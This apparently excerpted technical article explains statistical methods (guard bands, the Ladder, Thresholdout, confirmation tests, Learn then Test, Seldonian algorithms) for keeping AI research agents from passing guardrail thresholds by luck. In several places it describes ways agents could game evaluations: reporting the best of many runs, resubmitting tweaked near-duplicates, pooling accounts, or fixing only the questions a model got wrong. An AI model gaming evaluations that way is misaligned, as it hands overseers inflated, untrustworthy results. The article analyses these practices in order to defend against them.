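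There is also evidence that ordinary searches overfit very little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran Claude agents on eight machine learning tasks with a neutral prompt to try a range of approaches. Validation scores stayed close to scores on held-out data, which the agents never used. Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Validation results were more than 10% better than held-out results at 38 of 102 checkpoints in those runs. But most validation sets in the ordinary searches had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which leaves far less noise to exploit than 200 questions do.

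### Replication and selective reporting

Running the same model again is often good practice. Rank and colleagues ran their leading agents three times and reported the average and the spread, and Chen and colleagues trained each human idea with three random seeds. The cheating rules in the Anthropic study forbade the narrower practice of reporting the best of many seeds or evaluation runs.

Repeating an evaluation is honest if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance and counts every result. Suppose an agent tests the model at s = 0.7 ten times on independent sets of questions. If the agent reports the best result, the model passes 89% of the time. If it reports the average, the standard error shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.1 and the model passes only 0.4% of the time. If the agent may stop as soon as the running average passes, the model's chance of passing is at least the 20% it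 has on a single run, because the agent can stop after the first score.

Averaging ten results takes ten times as much evaluation, and it helps little if all ten runs use the same questions, so that only the sampled answers vary. In that case, the average still passes about 18% of the time.

If a leaderboard shows only each method's best score, readers can't tell replication from selective reporting. With a log of every submission, including failures, they can count the attempts and calculate the average score.

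### One verdict per model and a limit on submissions

The defence that needs the least compute is to score each set of weights only once. The evaluator fingerprints the weights, stores the first verdict and returns it whenever the same weights are resubmitted. This adds almost no overhead, but a model that truly meets the threshold and fails by chance will keep that verdict permanently.

A fingerprint check also stops only exact copies, since an agent can get a new fingerprint by changing one weight by a tiny amount. Fixed questions and deterministic scoring help because nearly identical models will then give nearly identical answers. But any luck in the choice of questions then affects every candidate.

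A submission budget also limits near-duplicates. The model at s = 0.8 is almost certain to pass at least once in 50 independent scorings, but has only a 36% chance in five. A tight budget can hurt honest work too. On the 32B model, the best passing score was still rising on the seventh day, so such a budget could have ended that search too early. If the budget applies to each candidate instead of the whole search, someone has to decide when two submissions count as the same candidate.

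### Reporting only clear improvements

Competition websites had this problem long before AI agents did. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reacts only to clear improvements:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, publish the new score.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

Competitors therefore learn nothing from small fluctuations. One version of the method automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the two submissions' scores on the same questions. If two models disagree on 10% of 200 questions, the margin is √(0.10/200), or 2.2 percentage points. The method's main drawback is that real improvements smaller than the margin go unreported.

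Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a simple attack. A competitor submits random answers to yes/no questions, keeps the sets that happen to score above half, and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers contain no real knowledge, but their score on an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels rose with the number of submissions. The Ladder's score was only slightly too high. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

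Bertran and colleagues also tested an even stricter version, in which agents learned only whether each submission had improved on the best so far. These agents did at least as well on all eight tasks as agents that saw full scores. The restriction also guarantees a limit on the error in the reported best scores, because few possible sequences of answers mean few possible final models. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the simplest form of the guarantee puts every reported best score within 4.7 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. With 200 questions, the same formula gives a margin of 23.5 points, which is too wide to be useful.

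Teams of agents weaken these guarantees. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant controls many accounts, the data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Twelve agents cooperating on a search should therefore count as one participant.

The Ladder is also a weaker defence against fresh noise than against learning from a fixed test. If each scoring is a new random draw, an unchanged model beats its first score by one standard error about 16% of the time. The Ladder also limits only the target score. A candidate with an excellent safety score and poor retain accuracy would take first place the first time it passed the guardrail by luck, so the guardrail needs its own limit on retries.

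### A holdout that gives noisy answers

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method called Thresholdout, which controls how much each answer reveals about the hidden data. The researcher can use a training set freely, while the evaluator has both that set and a hidden one. For each submission, the evaluator compares the scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new. If they disagree, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

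The guarantee requires a very large hidden test set. For a search with 150 submissions and a budget of ten disagreements, the constants in the published proof require about 160 million hidden examples to keep every answer within three points of the truth with 95% confidence. Such proofs are very conservative and the method may work with far fewer, but it guarantees nothing for a 200-question test. The added noise also makes individual verdicts less reliable, and an agent that resubmits gets new noise each time the scores disagree, until the budget runs out.

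A second method from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, is closer to a guardrail. It answers yes or no to questions such as whether accuracy is at least a given value, and it limits the number of failures instead of adding noise. That limit would give an agent good reason to test a candidate on its own data before submitting it, but it would have to be high. In the 32B search, 73 of 340 submissions failed a gate, so at a steady failure rate, a limit of ten failures would have been reached after about 47 submissions.

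## Adding a margin and retesting the winner

Limits on resubmission stop an agent from collecting extra draws, but an honest search still favours candidates that were lucky. A researcher who wants the final model to truly meet the threshold can require a measured value some way above it, retest a few finalists on questions the search never used, and report enough detail for others to judge the result.

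### A margin measured in standard errors

Suppose a candidate's true guardrail value is exactly t. Its measured value is more than 1.645 standard errors too high only 5% of the time. A rule that accepts a candidate only if

measured value ≥ t + 1.645 × SE

therefore gives any single infeasible candidate at most a 5% chance of a false pass, because a candidate further below t needs even more luck. The added distance is the *safety margin*. This is the non-inferiority rule again, with a fixed floor in place of a measured baseline. For a 1% chance of a false pass, the multiplier is 2.33.

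In the worked example, t is 67%, so SE is √(0.67 × 0.33/n). The last two columns of the table give the strongest setting whose true accuracy reaches the new pass line. Without noise, the best setting was s = 0.5, with a safety score of 75.

| Questions | Margin (points) | Measured accuracy needed (%) | Strength s | Safety score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.5 | 72.5 | none | none |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 69.4 | 0.21 | 38 |
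| 5,000 | 1.1 | 68.1 | 0.40 | 64 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 0.45 | 70 |

With 200 questions, a candidate must score above the untrained model's true accuracy of 70% to pass. Only adding questions can fix that, whatever the strength. The pass line falls to 70% at about 665 questions, and even then the untrained model would pass only half the time.

The settings in the table would also pass only half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing with 5,000 questions, a model needs a true accuracy of about 68.6%, which means a strength of 0.34 and a safety score of 56.

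### Guard bands and their two risks

Factories and test laboratories have the same problem when they measure a part against a specification, and they call the margin a *guard band*. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international organisation for legal metrology, distinguishes the *tolerance limit*, which applies to the true value, from the *acceptance limit*, which applies to the measured value. The guard band is the gap between the two limits.

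A wider band lowers the *consumer's risk*, which is the chance of accepting a bad item, and raises the *producer's risk*, which is the chance of rejecting a good one. The guide illustrates both with a machine that makes resistors, 10% of them outside the specification. The inspector's meter has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms, and the guard band at each end is half of that. Out of 100 typical resistors:

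| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification | 83 | 7 |
| Does not meet it | 1 | 9 |

Inspection cuts the share of shipped resistors that are bad from 10% to about 1%, but seven of the 16 rejected resistors are good.

A guard band of half a standard error would be far too narrow for a guardrail, because a model with a true value exactly at the threshold would still pass 31% of the time. That band works for resistors because the machine aims for the middle of the permitted range and most of its output is well away from the limits. OIML notes that a process that often produces items close to the limits gives more opportunity for wrong decisions, and an optimised search is such a process. One engineering standard cited in the guide defaults to a band of two standard errors, to keep the chance that an accepted item is bad at or below 2.3%. A lab can also set this chance directly.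 UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) gives an example with a single lower limit, where the laboratory accepts an item only if the probability of false acceptance is no higher than a chosen maximum.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. The guide's example is a police radar with an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police need a reading of about 107 km/h. This margin favours the driver, which is reasonable when the penalty is a court appearance.

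The capability check and the over-refusal gate in the Anthropic study also passed candidates when the data left doubt about whether they met the threshold. If the over-refusal gate on the 32B model had required a candidate's whole confidence interval to lie at or below 1.024, the winner, with an average of 1.047, would have failed. Only models that refused about as rarely as the untrained one could have passed, because the threshold was so tight. A guard band makes sense only with a threshold that permits some real loss. Anyone using a guard band has to decide how much extra refusal is tolerable, then run enough conversations to measure it.

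### The search moves to the new line

Candidates still gather when a margin is added, but in a different place. Suppose the search again tries 100 strengths, this time with 1,000 questions each and a pass line of 69.4%. The typical winner has a strength of about 0.45, a safety score of 70 and a true retain accuracy of 67.6%. A model like that averages 70.1% in the tests it passes, so it looks as if the method hasn't reduced retain accuracy at all.

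This winner is feasible, but about one search in five returns a winner that isn't. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, and the search includes dozens of infeasible candidates, any of which could pass by chance. With 1,000 candidates, about nine searches in ten return an infeasible winner.

One could widen the margin to cover every candidate. Allowing each of 100 candidates a 0.05% chance of a false pass keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%, but raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 3.29. With 1,000 questions, the pass line would be 71.9%, which again no candidate could reach. With 5,000, it would be 69.2%, and the best safety score would drop from 64 to 45. Retesting a few finalists takes much less work.

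### Chance constraints, a margin inside the search

In Bayesian optimisation the same margin can guide the choice of what to test next. A *chance constraint* requires a candidate to meet the threshold with at least a given probability:

P(R(x) ≥ t) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the model's prediction for R(x) is a normal curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), this is the same as

μ(x) − zσ(x) ≥ t,

where z is 1.645 for δ = 5%. The prediction has to clear the threshold by a multiple of its own uncertainty. In the worked example, a prediction with an error of 0.5 points must be at least 67.8%, which permits a strength of 0.43 and a safety score of 67. With an error of 2 points, it must be at least 70.3%, and no strength qualifies.

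This margin shrinks as the search tests more settings. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints* describes an algorithm that sorts all settings into three groups: those that meet the threshold even on the pessimistic estimate of the guardrail, those that miss it even on the optimistic estimate, and those that are undecided. The algorithm drops the second group. At each step, it tests either a promising setting, to raise the target score, or the undecided setting with the widest uncertainty, whichever looks more useful. Tests near the threshold make the predictions there more certain, so settings that were too uncertain to use become available.

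The term "chance constraint" has a second meaning. Eckman and colleagues discuss a call centre that has to answer, say, 80% of calls within 20 seconds. That probability is about how often individual calls wait too long, and it would remain even if the manager knew the call centre's performance exactly. In the search, the probability reflects the researcher's uncertainty about a fixed number, and asking more questions can bring it close to 0 or 1.

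A chance constraint is only as reliable as the predictions it uses. Thind and colleagues found with their engineering designs that an optimiser favours solutions the predictor rates too highly, so the winner still needs its own test.

### A fresh test for a few finalists

The second step is a *confirmation test* on questions that weren't used in the search. Luck on the old questions doesn't carry over to the new ones, so a finalist's chance of a false pass is again the 5% that the margin allows, however many candidates the search compared.

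Retesting can show that settings chosen to meet a limit exceed it on new data. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used a model called Jev, which estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, to block prompts before they reached a small language model. With a cut-off of 0.5, the share of harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. They also looked for the best filter settings under various caps on refusals of harmless prompts. With the settings they chose under a 10% cap, 14.0% of harmless prompts in held-out data were refused. They describe the thresholds they tuned on the evaluation data as exploratory.

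The Anthropic study split its data in a similar way for the target score. According to the full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents optimised against one set of benchmarks. From the leading methods, the researchers then chose the one that scored best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. That benchmark was no longer an unbiased test once they had used it to choose a method, so they relied on Petri audits, which they had not used for selection, for the final evaluation. A guardrail metric needs the same treatment, with one set of questions for the search and another for the finalists.

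Before the confirmation test, the researcher should write down the finalists, the number of questions and the pass rule. Suppose the finalists in the worked example have strengths of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.55, and each answers the same 5,000 fresh questions. A single finalist would need 68.1% to pass, but testing three finalists gives three chances of a false pass.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of finalists. Each finalist is allowed a 1.67% chance of a false pass, which raises the multiplier to 2.13 and the pass line to 68.4%.

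The alternative is to test the finalists in a fixed order, starting with the one most likely to pass and stopping at the first failure. Every finalist is then held to the ordinary line of 68.1%, with no correction for multiple tests. A false pass can happen only if the first infeasible finalist in the order passes, because testing stops if it fails. The chance of any false pass is therefore no higher than that finalist's chance of passing, which is at most 5%.

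| Strength s | Safety score S | True retain accuracy (%) | Chance of clearing 68.1% (fixed order) | Chance of clearing 68.4% (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43.75 | 69.25 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 64 | 68.08 | 49% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 79.75 | 66.37 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Testing in a fixed order gives the good finalists a better chance here, though the second is tested only if the first passes. But if the researcher starts with s = 0.55 because it has the best safety score, that finalist will almost certainly fail, and testing will stop with nothing accepted. The researcher also has to choose the order from earlier evidence, such as search scores or the strength of the method, and never from the confirmation results.

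### No second try on the same questions

If a finalist narrowly fails the confirmation test and the researcher makes it a little gentler in response, retesting it on the same questions makes them part of the search. Ten successive versions at the threshold would have up to a 40% chance of at least one false pass. The researcher, or an agent, could also learn which questions the model got wrong and fix only those.

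Two methods allow a valid second try. One is to include the gentler version among the finalists from the start. If the finalists are tested in a fixed order, the gentler version goes before the stronger one, so once it passes, it stays accepted even if the stronger one fails. The other is to hold back a second set of questions and split the allowed error rate in advance, with 2.5% for each round. The multiplier is then 1.96, and the pass line with 5,000 questions is 68.3%.

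If every candidate fails and no fresh questions remain, the researcher has to report that the search found no acceptable candidate, though the untrained model is still available.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this kind of confirmation into a general method. They start from a trained model with an adjustable setting, such as the cut-off above which a classifier reports a label. The user chooses a limit α on some error rate and a tolerance δ for the chance of breaking it. The method then has three steps:

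1. List the settings to consider. For each one, take as the hypothesis to disprove that its true error rate is above α.
2. On fresh data, calculate a p-value for each setting. This is the chance of a result at least as good as the measured one if the true error rate were exactly α.
3. Apply a correction for multiple tests, such as Bonferroni's or the fixed order, and return every setting that survives.

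With probability at least 1 − δ, all the surviving settings meet the limit. The user can therefore pick the one with the best target score, even if that score comes from the same data. If no setting survives, the method returns none.

In the worked example, the error rate is the share of wrong answers and α is 33%. If the three finalists' measured scores equalled their true ones, their p-values on 5,000 questions would be about 0.0004, 0.054 and 0.83. With δ = 5%, only s = 0.25 passes, and s = 0.4 narrowly fails.

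The guarantee assumes that the fresh examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the model will be used on later, but it holds for any model and any shape of data. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the p-value comes from the exact binomial formula, so it is valid even for small tests. The rank rule that Tong and colleagues used for false alarms relies on a similar binomial calculation, but it handles a single error rate that moves in only one direction as the cut-off rises. Learn then Test also covers error rates that go up and down as the setting changes.

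To cover several guardrails, the user tests each setting with the largest of its p-values for the separate limits. A finalist with p-values of 0.01 for retain accuracy and 0.04 for over-refusal is tested with 0.04, and if it passes the test, the guarantee covers both limits.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this with an image classifier that had to spot unfamiliar kinds of image. It could reject at most 5% of familiar images, and for the rest, its suggested labels had to include the true one at least 99% of the time. With 8,000 calibration images and δ set to 10%, the chosen settings broke a limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data. This matched the allowed rate, so the method gave up very little performance to get the guarantee. The classifier also flagged over 99% of images from a different collection as unfamiliar.

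### Seldonian algorithms

Learn then Test checks settings that someone has already listed. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the check into the learning algorithm. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where values above zero are unacceptable, and a tolerance δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

P(g(solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

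They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a fictional character. A typical one works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that does well on the objective and will probably pass the coming test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate.
4. If the bound is zero or below, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

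The guarantee comes entirely from the last two steps, so the search in step 2 can be crude or greedy without weakening it. A bad search only makes "No Solution Found" more common. This is useful when AI agents do the searching, because nobody has to trust how they found the candidate, as long as they never had access to the second part of the data.

The assumptions depend on which bound is used. Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent examples and a measure with known limits, but its bounds are wide. Student's t-test gives narrower bounds by assuming that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*.

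One test used a detailed simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm had to improve the rule for calculating insulin doses before meals without making low blood sugar more common. Across 200 trials, it never returned a rule that increased low blood sugar, and one to five months of simulated data were enough to find improvements. A standard algorithm often returned rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

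When there are several constraints, each has its own tolerance. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a longer account of the framework, explains that the guarantees hold separately. If three guardrails are each guaranteed to hold with a probability of at least 95%, the guarantee that all three hold is only at least 85%. To get 95% overall, the user can set each tolerance to 1.67%.

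Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the approach to language models. The target score was helpfulness and the guardrail was harmfulness, as rated by a model they had trained on human judgements. During training, a Lagrange multiplier enforced a stricter limit than the real one:

average harm + K × standard deviation of harm ≤ limit.

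K depends on the confidence level, the batch size and the size of the final test. Its two terms were inflated, by factors of four and two, because repeatedly evaluating models on the same data during a search produces overconfident estimates. The finished model then had to pass a test on prompts not used in training.

With a tolerance of 10%, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on a small model, and it never returned an unsafe one. This puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 9.5%, just low enough to support the guarantee. In another experiment, they compared their method with an earlier one that had neither the margin nor the final test. Both produced safe models at the three loosest limits, but only the new method did so at the two strictest. They ran each comparison once.

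The guarantee covers only the harm rating. If the rating model scores some kind of harm wrongly, the final test won't catch the error. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, so it can weaken if users find new ways to phrase harmful requests.

### What to report

A reader can judge a passing result if the report includes six items, none of which takes much effort to supply. The target score and the word "passed" are not enough. In the worked example, suppose the finalists at 0.25 and 0.4 passed the confirmation test and the one at 0.55 failed.

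| Item | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Retain accuracy of at least 67%, with the untrained model at 70% |
| Pass rule | Measured accuracy at least 1.645 standard errors above the threshold |
| Measured value in the search, with 95% interval | 70.2% on 1,000 questions (67.4% to 73.0%) |
| Candidates tried and rejected | 100 tried, 80 rejected |
| Retest | 68.3% on 5,000 fresh questions (67.0% to 69.6%), second of three finalists in a fixed order |
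| Safety score at other thresholds | About 48 at 68%, 64 at 67% and 74 at 66% |

The two measured values should appear together because the drop from 70.2% to 68.3% indicates roughly how much luck the search selected for. The number of candidates helps readers interpret the first value. Chen and colleagues report this number for the target score, noting that each leading result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so is biased upwards. The retest entry should also mention finalists that failed.

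The last row shows how much the result depends on the choice of threshold, which another researcher might have set differently. Moving the accuracy threshold by one point changes the safety score by 16 points in one direction and 10 in the other. Ideally, the researcher repeats the search at each threshold. If that isn't practical, they can make a rough estimate from the log of the original search, though it probably understates the gain from a looser threshold because the agents weren't optimising for one.

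Eckman and colleagues give another reason to include that row. Unless a threshold comes from something like a legal contract, a decision-maker may well accept a solution that barely misses it but does much better on the objective. With the scores at three thresholds, the decision-maker can make that choice openly.

### Whether a margin wastes performance

One objection to a margin is that it rules out good results. In the worked example, the margin for 5,000 questions lowers the safety score from 75 to 64, even though a model at s = 0.5 is acceptable because it meets the threshold exactly.

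The margin does lower the safety score, but a score of 75 was never achievable, because a noisy test can't reliably identify the model at s = 0.5. Without a margin, the search with 100 candidates and 200 questions typically returned a model with a safety score of 96 and a true retain accuracy of 62.3%. If a slightly lower accuracy is acceptable, it is better to lower the threshold and keep the margin. A threshold of 66% with 5,000 questions allows a safety score of 74, and readers know what accuracy the rule protects.

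The shadow price gives a quick estimate of what a margin costs. In a convex problem, the loss is at least

shadow price × 1.645 × SE.

For 5,000 questions, this is 8.3 × 1.1, or about 9 points, and the actual loss is 11. If the shadow price is zero and the winner has enough slack to cover the margin, adding the margin causes no loss. If the shadow price is high, a longer test is worthwhile. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 questions halves the margin and recovers 6 of the 11 points.

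A longer test also reduces both kinds of error, whereas a wider margin reduces one and increases the other. In one of OIML's examples without a guard band, a meter five times as precise cuts the consumer's risk from 0.1% to 0.04% and the producer's risk from 1.5% to 0.07%. Whether the better meter is worth buying depends on its price and on the cost of the mistakes it would prevent.

A search takes less compute if only the finalists answer the extra questions. Suppose the search uses 1,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions for each of 100 candidates, and three finalists answer the other 13,042. The models answer about 139,000 questions, compared with 1.4 million if every candidate took the full test. The margin in the confirmation test is 0.7 points, and the best safety score that clears it is about 69.

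A paired comparison also helps if the rule permits a three-point loss from the untrained model instead of setting a floor of 67%. With 5,000 questions, and the two models' results differing on 10% of them, pairing cuts the margin from 1.1 points to 0.7 and raises the safety score from 64 to 68.
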